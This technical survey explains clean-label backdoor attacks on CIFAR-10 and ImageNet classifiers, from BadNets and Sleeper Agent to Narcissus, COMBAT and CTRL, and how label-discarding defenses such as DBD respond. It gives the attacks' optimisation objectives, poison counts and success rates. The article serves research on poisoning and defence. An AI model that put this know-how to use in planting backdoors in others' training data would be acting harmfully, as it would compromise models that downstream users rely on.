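# Clean-label backdoor attacks on defenses that discard training labels

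## What are clean-label backdoors, and how do defenses that discard labels work?

A backdoor is a learned behavior that appears only when an input contains a certain pattern, called the trigger. An image model with a backdoor classifies ordinary images correctly but assigns images containing the trigger to a target class that the attacker chose beforehand. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the attack in the setting of outsourced training, where a user pays someone else to train a network. The returned network has excellent accuracy on the user's own validation images but misbehaves on inputs the attacker chooses.

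An attacker does not need to run the training, though, because developers often gather images from the internet or third parties, and anyone who supplies a few of those images can poison the data. Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, separate two kinds of poisoning by what happens to the labels. In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the attacker alters only images that already belong to the target class and keeps their correct labels.

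Since 2022, several defenses have withheld labels during part of training to try to stop backdoors. A backdoor links a trigger to a label, so a network that learns image features without labels should have nothing to link the trigger to. This reasoning fits dirty-label attacks well, but it is much less clear whether it also covers clean-label attacks. Knowing which stages of training use labels helps explain why.

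### Two ways to poison CIFAR-10

Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel color photographs. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each of ten classes, and 10,000 test images.

In a dirty-label attack with "bird" as the target class, the attacker picks 75 training images at random, most of which are not birds. The attacker adds a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white pattern to a corner of each image and changes its label to "bird". These poisons make up 0.15% of the training set, and their number equals 1.5% of the bird class. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, reproduced the attack on CIFAR-10 and found that about 75 poisons were enough to plant a backdoor.

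The weakness of this attack is that a picture of a truck labeled "bird" looks wrong to anyone who checks. Turner and colleagues showed that checking a few hundred images can be enough to find some of the poisons. They trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images and used it to compute the loss for each image in a training set of 50,000 that contained 100 poisons. The loss is higher when the classifier gives less probability to an image's label. The 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisons, while 300 images drawn at random would contain fewer than one on average.

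A clean-label attacker with the same target can modify only images of birds. Suppose the attacker adds the corner pattern to 300 of the 5,000 birds and leaves the labels alone. That is 6% of the target class but 0.6% of the training set, and the two percentages are easy to confuse when comparing experiments. A person who inspects the 300 images sees birds labeled "bird". But adding the pattern is rarely enough. When Turner and colleagues tried it on 25% of the target class (2.5% of the training set), the attack succeeded on more than half of the test images for only one of the ten possible target classes. A model that can recognize a bird by its shape doesn't need the pattern, so clean-label attackers usually also distort the birds to make them harder to recognize.

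### What the attacker and the defender can do

*Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2022) sets out the threat model that most of this literature follows. The attacker can change the training set at will but cannot change anything else, such as the network's structure or the loss function. The defender has full control of the training but does not have a set of images known to be clean, which many other defenses need. *The Victim and The Beneficiary* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) makes the same assumptions and states explicitly that the defender does not know the trigger, the target class or the poisoning rate, which is the share of the training set that is poisoned.

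Some later defenses relax these terms. *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset* (Gao, 2023) gives the defender ten clean images per class, or 100 for CIFAR-10. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) lets the defender use CLIP, a public model trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Assumptions about the attacker's knowledge also vary. Turner and colleagues assume the attacker knows the victim's architecture and training procedure, while Huang and colleagues, in their main tests, assume the attacker knows nothing about the defense.

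Two numbers describe the outcome. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the model classifies correctly. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered test images from other classes that the model assigns to the target class. Write $f$ for the model, $T$ for the operation that adds the trigger, $t$ for the target class, and $(x, y)$ for a test image with its true class. Then

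$$\text{clean accuracy} = \Pr[f(x) = y], \qquad \text{ASR} = \Pr[f(T(x)) = t \mid y \neq t].$$

Without the condition $y \neq t$, a harmless model would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 because it recognizes triggered birds as birds. Abbasi and colleagues define the rate this way, over all test images, while Turner, Huang and Xu, with their colleagues, all exclude the target class. Even with the target class excluded, a harmless model does not score zero, because it mistakes some other images for birds. If it has 92% clean accuracy and its errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, its ASR is about 0.9%.

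### Why learn features without labels?

A neural network for image classification consists of an encoder, which turns an image into a list of numbers called features, and a classifier, a small final layer that turns the features into a probability for each class. In standard training, both parts learn together from labeled images. Huang and colleagues blame this joint training for backdoors. They trained networks on poisoned CIFAR-10 data and plotted the features in two dimensions. After standard training, the poisoned images formed their own cluster, which means the encoder had learned to represent the trigger. When they trained the encoder on the same images without labels, the poisoned images were scattered among images of their true classes.

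These maps offer only visual evidence, and they come from encoders trained ten times longer than those in the defense itself. Still, the maps led Huang and colleagues to a procedure they named decoupling-based backdoor defense (DBD). It was the first backdoor defense built on decoupled training, which trains the encoder without labels and then trains the classifier. DBD has three stages.

### Stage 1: the encoder learns without labels

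A network trained without labels still needs a task, and in self-supervised learning that task comes from the images themselves. DBD uses SimCLR, a self-supervised method from *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (Chen, Kornblith and colleagues, 2020). SimCLR makes two randomly altered copies, or views, of every image in a batch, and the network learns to recognize which views come from the same image.

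A batch of $N$ images gives $2N$ views. The encoder turns each view into features, and a small extra network, the projection head, turns the features into a vector $z$. Two views of one image form a positive pair, and for each of them the other $2(N-1)$ views in the batch serve as negatives. For a positive pair $(i, j)$ the loss, which Chen and colleagues call NT-Xent, is

$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}.$$

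Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature $\tau$ sets how sharply the loss distinguishes more similar views from less similar ones. The fraction is like the probability of picking the right partner out of all the other views in the batch.

Suppose a batch contains two images, a dog and a truck, and $\tau = 0.5$. If one view of the dog has similarity 0.9 with the other view of the dog and 0.1 with each view of the truck, the fraction is $e^{1.8}/(e^{1.8} + 2e^{0.2}) \approx 0.71$ and the loss is 0.34. If all three similarities were equal, the fraction would be one third and the loss 1.10. Training therefore draws the views of one image together and pushes other images away. In DBD a batch has 512 images, so each view has one partner and 1,022 negatives. After training, the defender discards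 the projection head and keeps the encoder.

This loss doesn't use class labels, and even two different dogs in one batch count as negatives for each other. Yet the resulting features group images largely by content. Chen and colleagues tested this on ImageNet, a much larger photo dataset, by training only a linear classifier on top of finished SimCLR features. The classifier reached 76.5% accuracy, matching a standard network trained with labels throughout.

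The alterations determine what the encoder learns. SimCLR cuts out a random piece covering 8% to 100% of the image's area, stretches it to full size, and flips it left to right half the time. It then distorts the colors, sometimes removing them altogether, and blurs half of the views. Chen and colleagues found that no single alteration was enough, and that combining cropping with color distortion worked especially well. Crops of one image tend to have similar colors, so a network trained only on crops can match them by color and learn little about shapes. Color distortion removes that shortcut. When Chen and colleagues raised the strength of the color distortion from one eighth to full, the accuracy of SimCLR features on ImageNet rose from 59.6% to 63.2%, whereas the accuracy of a network trained with labels fell slightly.

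Huang and colleagues expect these alterations to also help the defender by damaging the trigger. A random crop often cuts off a small square in a corner, so two views of a poisoned image will often not both contain it. The encoder then has to match the views by what they still share, which is the dog. Huang and colleagues trained the encoder for only 100 epochs (an epoch is one pass through the data) because keeping it free of the trigger mattered more to them than getting the best possible features. Replacing SimCLR with MoCo-V2 or BYOL, which are also self-supervised methods, made little difference to their results.

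### Stage 2: all labels return, and the loss sorts the images

The defender now freezes the encoder and trains the classifier for ten epochs on all 50,000 images with their original labels, including the false ones. This step should expose dirty-label poisons. A dog image with the trigger and the false label "bird" has features close to those of other dog images, thousands of which are labeled "dog". The classifier cannot give "bird" a high probability for this image without also misclassifying its neighbors, so the poison keeps a high loss, as an accidentally mislabeled image would.

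Because the poisons now resemble labeling errors, Huang and colleagues borrowed a loss function from research on training with wrong labels. The usual loss in classification is cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the image's label. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels*, add a reverse term in which prediction and label trade places:

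$$\ell = \alpha \,(-\log p_y) + \beta \Big(-\sum_k p_k \log q_k\Big).$$

The label distribution $q$ is 1 for the given class and 0 for all others, so the reverse term contains $\log 0$. Wang and colleagues replace $\log 0$ with a negative constant $A$. The given class contributes nothing, since $\log 1 = 0$, and each other class contributes $-A p_k$. The reverse term is therefore $-A(1 - p_y)$, which never exceeds $-A$, however low a probability the model assigns to the given class.

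DBD sets $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 1$. The table below shows three cases with these weights and $A = -4$, the value Wang and colleagues used for CIFAR-10 in their main comparison. "Pull" is the size of the gradient with respect to the model's score for the given label, or how strongly the image pushes the model towards that label in one training step.

| Image and its label | $p_y$ | Cross-entropy: loss | Cross-entropy: pull | Symmetric: loss | Symmetric: pull |
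|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear dog, "dog" | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Blurry dog, "dog" | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 2.07 | 1.05 |
| Triggered dog, "bird" | 0.02 | 3.91 | 0.98 | 4.31 | 0.18 |

Both losses fall as $p_y$ rises, so for a finished model they would rank the images in the same order. The symmetric loss helps during training. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the poison changes the classifier most of the three images, and the classifier eventually learns its false label. Under the symmetric loss, the poison changes the classifier least and the blurry dog changes it most, so the classifier learns difficult but correctly labeled images and largely leaves the false labels unlearned, with a high loss. Huang and colleagues plotted both losses for a BadNets attack with a poisoning rate of 20% (twice as many poisons as the target class has images) and found a much wider gap between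 poisons and clean images with the symmetric loss.

Wang and colleagues also prove that the reverse term alone tolerates random wrong labels, as long as fewer than 90% of labels are wrong when there are ten classes. A backdoor attacker gives all the mislabeled examples the same label, so these errors are not random. The proof for such errors needs stronger assumptions, including that some classifier could fit the correct labels perfectly.

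The defender next ranks all images by loss. The half with the lowest loss keeps its labels and forms the trusted pool, and the other half loses its labels and forms the unlabeled pool. Gao describes training-time defenses in general as ways of dividing a poisoned dataset into a clean pool and a polluted one. DBD is designed only to keep poisons very rare in the trusted pool, not to divide the dataset exactly. In a test with 2,500 BadNets poisons (5% of the training set, and half the size of the target class), 8 of the poisons ended up among the 25,000 trusted images. A random half would have contained about 1,250. With two other dirty-label attacks, the trusted pool contained 6 and 38 poisons. The split also removes correct labels from about 22,500 clean images.

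### Stage 3: the model guesses the missing labels

If DBD stopped here, the model would be fairly safe but not very accurate, because the encoder has never adjusted to the classes. In the last stage, DBD trains the whole network again, including the encoder, using MixMatch (Berthelot, Carlini and colleagues, 2019), a semi-supervised method that combines labeled and unlabeled images.

The model guesses a label for each unlabeled image and then trains on that guess, called a pseudo-label. To make the guess, it classifies two randomly cropped and flipped versions of the image and averages the predictions. It then sharpens the average by raising each probability to the power $1/T$ and rescaling so that they sum to one. DBD uses $T = 0.5$, so each probability is squared before rescaling. An average of 60% dog, 30% cat and 10% horse becomes about 78%, 20% and 2%.

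MixMatch then blends images in pairs, a technique called MixUp. Each new training image is a weighted average of two others, which may come from either pool, and its label is the same weighted average of their labels or pseudo-labels. The total loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{labeled}} + \lambda_u \, \mathcal{L}_{\text{unlabeled}}.$$

The loss on labeled images is cross-entropy. The loss on unlabeled images is the squared difference between prediction and pseudo-label, which Berthelot and colleagues chose because it has an upper limit, so a wrong pseudo-label does less harm. DBD weights the unlabeled loss by $\lambda_u = 15$ on CIFAR-10. The method needs few labels. Berthelot and colleagues got an error rate of 6.24% on CIFAR-10 with 4,000 labels, against 4.17% for the same network with all 50,000. DBD still has 25,000 labels at this point, although they belong to the easier images.

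A dog image with the trigger no longer has the label "bird" once it is in the unlabeled pool. If the model recognizes the dog, the pseudo-label is "dog", and training on the image teaches the model to ignore the trigger. This only works while the model is clean. Zhu and colleagues, whose defense has a similar last stage, point out that a model that still has a backdoor will pseudo-label poisons as the target class, which strengthens the backdoor.

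Stage 3 runs for 190 epochs on CIFAR-10, and the defender repeats the split after each one. The current model scores all 50,000 images with the symmetric loss, and the half with the lowest loss becomes the new trusted pool. An image can lose its label in one epoch and get it back in the next. This lets the defender correct early mistakes, but if the model starts to associate the trigger with the target class, the poisons' loss falls and more of them return to the trusted pool with their labels. Huang and colleagues did not see this happen with a trusted pool of half the data, though they warn that a very large pool can recreate the backdoor during this stage.

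It is therefore only partly true that DBD discards labels:

| Stage | What trains | Labels in use | Epochs on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Encoder | None | 100 |
| 2 | Classifier | All 50,000 | 10 |
| 3 | Whole network | 25,000 at a time, chosen anew after each epoch | 190 |

The procedure also takes a lot of computation. Huang and colleagues put SimCLR at roughly four times the computation of standard training and MixMatch at roughly twice.

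### What this does to a dirty-label attack

Huang and colleagues reported that DBD cut the ASR of the BadNets attack on CIFAR-10 from 100% to 0.96%, with a 2 by 2 pixel square as the trigger and the same 2,500 poisons. Clean accuracy fell from 94.92% to 92.41%. A model with that accuracy and no backdoor would have an ASR of about 0.8% from ordinary errors, so the backdoor had almost no effect.

They also varied the stages of the defense to see which one removed the backdoor. When they replaced the self-supervised encoder with one from standard training and changed nothing else, the ASR stayed at 100%. When they kept the self-supervised encoder, trained the classifier on all labels, and skipped the third stage, the ASR fell to about 5%, but clean accuracy was only 82%. Learning features without labels thus removed most of this backdoor, and stage 3 mainly restored the lost accuracy.

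This result has not held for every dirty-label attack. Xu and colleagues retested DBD in 2025, also with a 5% poisoning rate, and measured an ASR of 2.6% for BadNets but 100% for Blend, which mixes a faint second picture into the whole image. Huang and colleagues had reported 1.73% for an attack of the same type. A trigger that covers the whole image survives any crop, which may partly explain the 100% ASR but not why the two tests disagree.

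To stop dirty-label attacks, DBD relies on a mismatch between a poisoned image's content and its label. This mismatch keeps the triggered dog away from the birds in stage 1 and gives it a high loss in stage 2. A triggered bird labeled "bird" has no such mismatch. It belongs with the birds whether or not labels are used, and if it enters the trusted pool, it does so with a correct label. Xu and colleagues therefore identify clean-label attacks as the weak point of this family of defenses, although Huang and colleagues had reported that DBD stopped the one clean-label attack they tried.

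## How does an attacker plant a backdoor without changing any label?

A clean-label attacker has to make the model learn a trigger from images that it can classify without one. Under cross-entropy, if the model gives a bird photo a probability of 0.95 for "bird", the gradient on the "bird" logit has a magnitude of only 0.05, so the model learns almost nothing from a trigger in the photo's corner. At a probability of 0.10, the magnitude would be 0.90, and learning the trigger would be an easy way to reduce the loss. The poisoned photos must look like birds to a person, but the better the model recognizes them as birds, the less it learns from the trigger.

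Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) measured this handicap in *Narcissus* by running the same attacks with and without false labels. Each attack used 25 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, which is 0.05% of the training set and equivalent to 0.5% of the bird class. With false labels, the ASR was 88.12% for the BadNets trigger and 77.99% for Blend. It was only 2.60% for BadNets and 1.40% for Blend when the poisons were correctly labeled birds.

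Poisoning more images makes the attack more effective but also easier to detect. The BadNets trigger's success rate passed 90% once the trigger was in 70% of the bird images (7% of the training set). By then, accuracy on clean birds had dropped from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, and a defender who compared the classes would notice. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the whole target class, the model relied on the trigger so completely that it misclassified clean images of that class.

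*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences*, a 2021 survey, groups the early methods into specially designed trigger signals, feature collision, and the suppression of natural features. Later attackers also optimized the trigger itself.

### Weakening the natural features

In the label-consistent attack, Turner and colleagues make the birds harder to recognize before adding the trigger. Their more effective method uses adversarial perturbations, small changes to an image that cause a classifier to make mistakes. Attackers normally apply them to the inputs of a finished model, but here they go into the training images. For a bird image $x$ with label $y$, the attacker looks for

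$$x_{\text{adv}} = \arg\max_{\|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon} \mathcal{L}(x', y),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of a classifier the attacker has already trained. This classifier is a surrogate model, standing in for the victim's model, which doesn't exist yet. The limit $\varepsilon$ keeps the image recognizable. Turner and colleagues allowed a Euclidean distance of 300 with pixel values from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over the 3,072 color values of a CIFAR-10 image, that is a change of about 5 levels each.

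The other method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which turns a short list of numbers, the latent vector, into an image. The attacker finds latent vectors $z_1$ and $z_2$ that approximately reproduce a bird and an image from another class, such as a horse. The poison is then

$$x = G\big((1-\tau)z_1 + \tau z_2\big),$$

where $G$ is the GAN and $\tau$ sets how far the image moves towards the horse. At $\tau = 0.2$, the value Turner and colleagues chose, people still see a bird.

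With adversarial perturbations, 75 poisons (1.5% of the target class, 0.15% of the training set) gave an ASR above 50% for half of the ten target classes. Interpolated images were less effective, and Turner and colleagues suggest this is because they are blurry. When a poison contains little information besides the trigger, a model can link the trigger weakly to "bird", but this link fails on a sharp photo of a truck. An adversarially perturbed bird contains features of a wrong class, so the model must learn to follow the trigger even when other features contradict it. A test with random noise supports this explanation, since a little noise on the poisons strengthened the attack and a lot weakened it. With the trigger removed, the model's loss on the poisons also stayed high throughout training, so it was classifying them mainly by the trigger.

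Those 75 poisons had a fully visible corner pattern, and the victim trained without random crops or flips. When Turner and colleagues added crops and flips, a pattern in one corner became nearly useless. After they copied it to all four corners, the attack worked better with crops and flips than without them. They also tried a faint pattern that changes pixels by only 16 levels, which needed about 300 poisons (6% of the target class, 0.6% of the training set).

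An attacker can use a stronger trigger at test time than in the training data, since people may never inspect the test images. Whenever the faint pattern had an ASR above 20%, showing the full pattern at test time raised the ASR to nearly 100%. SIG, Narcissus and CTRL, described below, also use a stronger trigger at test time.

Turner and colleagues tested an attacker who knows the victim's architecture and has images from the same source. They also tested one whose surrogate was a different type of network, trained on a different dataset. The second attacker's perturbations still worked, though less well.

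### Adding a signal and leaving the content alone

Barni, Kallas and Tondi (2019), in *A new Backdoor Attack in CNNs by training set corruption*, do nothing to make the images harder to recognize. Their attack, which later papers call SIG, adds a faint wave to part of the target class. The value added at row $i$ and column $j$ of an image with $m$ columns is

$$v(i,j) = \Delta \sin\!\left(\frac{2\pi j f}{m}\right).$$

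The value depends only on the column, so the wave appears as vertical stripes. In tests on German traffic signs, $\Delta$ was 20 and $f$ was 6, so six waves crossed the image, each making pixels at most 20 levels brighter or darker. The stripes are almost invisible. For MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits on a dark background, Barni and colleagues used a ramp that slowly brightens from left to right. They switched to a wave for the more complex traffic signs because the ramp was hard for the network to detect there.

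Barni and colleagues want the network to assign any image containing the signal to the target class, while still recognizing images of that class without it. The signal must appear in enough of the class's images for the network to learn it, but not in so many that the network stops learning what the class looks like. Because the images' content stays easy to recognize, the attack needs many poisoned images. With the digit 4 as the target class, poisoning 20% of the class (about 2% of the training set) gave an attack success rate of 23%, and poisoning 30% (about 3%) gave 67%. The success rate dropped quickly when less than 20% of the class was poisoned.

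The results for traffic signs are harder to judge. Barni and colleagues averaged them over only the seven classes that were easiest to attack, so the average over all classes must be lower.

SIG's offsetting advantage is that the attacker needs no surrogate model and no knowledge of the victim's network, just some images of the target class.

### Giving a bird the features of a dog

Feature collision began as an attack without a trigger. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, wanted a model to misclassify one particular test image, which the attacker never modifies. Let $s$ be that image, say a certain dog, and let $b$ be an image from the target class, a bird. Write $\phi(x)$ for the features that the encoder computes for an image $x$. The poison is

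$$p = \arg\min_x \; \|\phi(x) - \phi(s)\|_2^2 + \beta \,\|x - b\|_2^2.$$

The first term moves the poison towards the dog in feature space. The second keeps its pixels close to those of the bird, and $\beta$ sets the balance between the two. A person correctly labels the result "bird". To fit that label, the classifier has to extend its "bird" region to include the poison, which the encoder maps to a point right next to the real dog.

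In a test with dogs and fish, a single poison was enough in all 1,099 trials, each with a different test image. The conditions favored the attacker, who knew the encoder exactly. The victim kept the encoder frozen and trained only the last layer, which had more weights (2,048) than there were training images (1,801), so it could fit any poison. On average, the poison rotated the boundary between the classes by 23 degrees.

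When training updated all the layers, the early ones adjusted until the poison had ordinary target-class features again. The boundary hardly moved, and the test image stayed in its own class. Shafahi and colleagues compensated by blending a faint copy of the test image into each of 50 poisons, which got birds classified as dogs in about 60% of attempts.

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, turned feature collision into a backdoor. They replaced the single test image with a dog that has the trigger pasted on it, written $\tilde{s}$:

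$$z = \arg\min_{x} \|\phi(x) - \phi(\tilde{s})\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x - b\|_\infty < \varepsilon.$$

The constraint limits the change in any color value to $\varepsilon$, which was 16 levels in most tests. A poison made from one dog would work only for that dog with the trigger in that position, so Saha and colleagues made many poisons together. In each round they sampled new dog images, pasted the trigger in random places, and paired each poison with a triggered image that had similar features. The victim's model learns to respond to the trigger even though the trigger never appears in the training data.

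One test of this attack used ten pairs of ImageNet classes. For each pair, the training set had 800 clean images of each class, plus 100 poisons labeled as the target class. The poisons made up about 11% of the target class and 6% of the training set. The trigger covered less than 2% of the image, and accuracy on triggered images of the other class fell from 98.7% to 43.7%.

Like Shafahi and colleagues, they assumed a known, pre-trained encoder. When the poisons targeted features from an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images was 50.4% if the victim retrained only the last layer and 64.6% if the victim retrained the last three, so retraining more layers weakened the attack. The attack also works best against one class at a time. In a test with 20 classes, it succeeded on 69.3% of triggered images from a single chosen class and 30.7% of those from all other classes.

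*Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) also identifies differences between encoders as the main obstacle to feature collision. Its attack therefore surrounds the chosen test image with poisons in feature space, instead of relying on a single poison at the image's position.

### Copying the effect of a false label

If the victim trains a new network from scratch, the attacker has no fixed features to aim at. Souri, Fowl and colleagues (2021), in *Sleeper Agent*, aim at the training steps instead. A dirty-label attacker would add triggered dogs labeled "bird", and each of them would produce a gradient, which determines how a training step changes the network's weights. Souri and colleagues alter correctly labeled birds so that they produce a similar gradient. The attacker minimizes

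$$\mathcal{A} = 1 - \frac{\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}} \cdot \nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}}{\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}\|\,\|\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}\|}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the altered bird images with their correct labels, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on dog images that contain the trigger and are labeled "bird". $\mathcal{A}$ is 0 when the two gradients point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. When $\mathcal{A}$ is small, training on the altered bird images changes the network much as training on the mislabeled dog images would, even though the training set contains no false labels and no trigger.

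The gradients depend on the weights of the victim's network, which the attacker cannot see and which change throughout training. Souri and colleagues estimate the gradients with a surrogate network, which they retrain several times on the poisoned data while designing the poisons. They also choose which birds to alter, preferring those with the largest gradients. With 500 poisons (1% of the training set, 10% of the target class), the ASR was 34% with neither step, 59% with retraining alone, 63% with selection alone, and 85% with both.

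These results are for a surrogate that shares the victim's architecture. Poisons designed on a single ResNet-18 had an ASR of only about 30% against other architectures. Using several different networks as surrogates raised the average to 54% when none matched the victim, and to 73% when one did. Sleeper Agent therefore doesn't need the victim's network, but its success depends heavily on how closely the surrogates resemble it. Souri and colleagues also measured success on one source class at a time, which is easier than making the trigger work on every class.

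Souri and colleagues compared Sleeper Agent with two earlier attacks, the hidden-trigger attack and the label-consistent attack, on networks trained from scratch, again with 1% of the training set poisoned. Averaged over three architectures, Sleeper Agent's success rate was 80%, while both earlier attacks stayed around 4%. The comparison puts the label-consistent attack at a disadvantage, because they faded its trigger until no pixel changed by more than 16 levels.

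Choosing the right images can help other clean-label attacks too. *Wicked Oddities* (2024) studies an attacker who has only images of the target class and knows nothing about the victim's model or the other classes. Even then, choosing images carefully makes the attack more successful than choosing them at random.

### Making the trigger look like the class

The label-consistent, hidden-trigger and Sleeper Agent attacks all start with an arbitrary trigger, such as a colored square that has nothing to do with birds. Zeng and colleagues argue that this is why they need so many poisons. In their own attack, Narcissus, they calculate a trigger $\delta$ that makes images of the target class $t$ look even more typical of that class:

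$$\delta^* = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; \sum_{x \in D_t} \mathcal{L}(x + \delta,\, t).$$

$D_t$ is the attacker's set of target-class images, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss of a surrogate. The label-consistent attack maximizes this kind of loss to hide the bird, whereas Narcissus minimizes it to find a pattern that strongly pushes the surrogate toward predicting "bird". The victim's model can learn this trigger without ignoring the bird, because the trigger resembles features that the model learns anyway to recognize birds.

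The attacker needs much less information than in the earlier surrogate-based attacks. Zeng and colleagues give the example of someone who supplies photos of their own face to a face recognition system without knowing who else is in the dataset. This attacker can train a surrogate on public images of other people, then fine-tune it on their own photos, which are the target class. For CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet, a photo dataset without the CIFAR-10 classes, then fine-tuned it on the bird images.

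With 25 poisoned images (0.05% of the training set, 0.5% of the bird class), Narcissus reached an ASR of 97.36%, compared with 3.21% for the label-consistent attack. The choice of surrogate mattered much less than for Sleeper Agent, with ASRs from 82% to 100% across all nine surrogate-victim pairings of three architectures. Zeng and colleagues attribute this to the trigger pointing towards the inside of the target class, a direction that depends mostly on the images of that class and less on a particular network's decision boundaries.

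The trigger is faint noise over the whole image, at most 16 levels in the training data and three times as strong at test time. People may miss it, but a detector that looks for unusual high-frequency patterns found all the triggered images. When Zeng and colleagues restricted the trigger to low frequencies, the detector found only 59%. This version reached an ASR of 90% with 0.8% of the training set poisoned (8% of the target class).

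*DFB* (2023) reduces the requirements further with a clean-label attack that uses no training images. The attacker only has to know the target class.

### Is an optimized trigger still a backdoor?

A pattern that strongly suggests "bird" might fool even a model trained without any poisoned images. The pattern would then be an adversarial perturbation, and removing every poison from the training data would not stop it. Huynh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem while building the attack in *COMBAT*.

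COMBAT uses a small network, the generator, to create different noise for each image. The generator and a surrogate take turns training. The surrogate trains on data poisoned with the current noise, as the victim later will, and the generator then adjusts the noise to fool the surrogate more often. The generator minimizes the sum of three terms:

$$\mathcal{L}_a + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\ell_2} + \lambda_d \mathcal{L}_d.$$

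$\mathcal{L}_a$ is low when the surrogate assigns triggered images to the target class, and $\mathcal{L}_{\ell_2}$ is low when the noise is faint. $\mathcal{L}_d$ is low when a separate classifier, trained on clean data, still assigns the triggered images to their true classes. Without $\mathcal{L}_d$, the trigger had an attack success rate (ASR) of 91.29% on a model trained with no poisons. With it, the ASR fell to 6.60% on an unpoisoned model and was 97.73% on a poisoned one.

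A high attack success rate (ASR) proves a backdoor only if the same trigger fails on a clean model. Huynh and colleagues describe Narcissus as quite similar to an adversarial attack, which could also fool a clean model. Zeng and colleagues list an ASR of 0.44% for an unpoisoned CIFAR-10 model. That would rule out this explanation, but they give a single figure for all the attacks they compare, so it may not have been measured with the Narcissus trigger.

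Huynh and colleagues also compared most of these attacks on CIFAR-10 with no defense. The table shows the ASR with 2,500 poisons (5% of the training set, 50% of the target class) and with 25 poisons (0.05% of the training set, 0.5% of the target class).

| Attack | 2,500 poisons | 25 poisons |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets trigger with correct labels | 5.49% | 0.79% |
| Label-consistent | 65.69% | 0.79% |
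| SIG | 69.35% | 0.27% |
| Sleeper Agent | 60.90% | 9.06% |
| Narcissus | 89.09% | 47.86% |
| COMBAT | 97.73% | 72.31% |

Only the attacks with an optimized trigger worked with 25 poisons. Narcissus's 47.86% is about half of what Zeng and colleagues reported with the same number of poisons, but Huynh and colleagues used a different target class and did not strengthen the Narcissus trigger at test time. The triggers also differ in strength. The label-consistent attack's square, for example, is fully visible, while COMBAT changes pixels by at most 10 levels in the first column and 16 in the second.

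COMBAT needs more data than Narcissus because its surrogate and clean classifier both train on labeled images from all classes. On CIFAR-10, it matters little whether the victim has the same architecture as the surrogate, since the ASR was at least 87% for three other architectures. On a set of ten ImageNet classes, however, the ASR dropped to 23% when the victim used a vision transformer, a very different type of network. Huynh and colleagues attribute the drop to the small size of the dataset.

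### A trigger for training without labels

All of these attacks except CTRL were originally designed for models that learn from labels. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (Li, Pang and colleagues, 2022) introduced CTRL to attack encoders that learn without labels. As in the other attacks, the poisons are images of the target class. Self-supervised learning makes two views of each image with random crops and color changes, and the trigger has to survive in both.

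An image can be written as a sum of waves with different frequencies. CTRL adds a fine repeating pattern to the whole image by strengthening a few fixed frequencies, so even a small crop contains part of the pattern. The attack changes only the color channels, not brightness, because people are less sensitive to small changes in color. The pattern is practically invisible in the training data, and the attacker doubles its strength at test time.

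Li and colleagues assume that the attacker has a small set of target-class images and knows nothing about the encoder, the classifier or the training method. Their attack, CTRL, needs no surrogate model because its trigger is fixed in advance. They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 (10% of the target class, bird) and trained the encoder with SimCLR, the method DBD uses. CTRL reached an ASR of 85.3%, although the figure in the paper's abstract is at least 99%. A square trigger in a fixed corner reached 10.5%, about the same as random guessing. The encoder evidently linked CTRL's trigger to the target class without labels, probably because both views of each poisoned image show the trigger together with a bird.

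### Poisons from an image generator

A more recent attack hides the trigger at an earlier point, while a generative model is creating the image. Developers with small datasets sometimes add artificial images to them. Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, found that existing clean-label attacks, including COMBAT, work much less well on such images. Their attack, InvLBA, uses Stable Diffusion, which first creates an image as a compressed latent representation $z$ and then converts it to pixels. The attacker changes that representation to

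$$z' = (1 + w)\,z + b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ are the same for all poisons. The attacker learns them with the help of a surrogate that has the victim's architecture. Xiang and colleagues report that this raises the ASR by 46.43% on average compared with existing methods.

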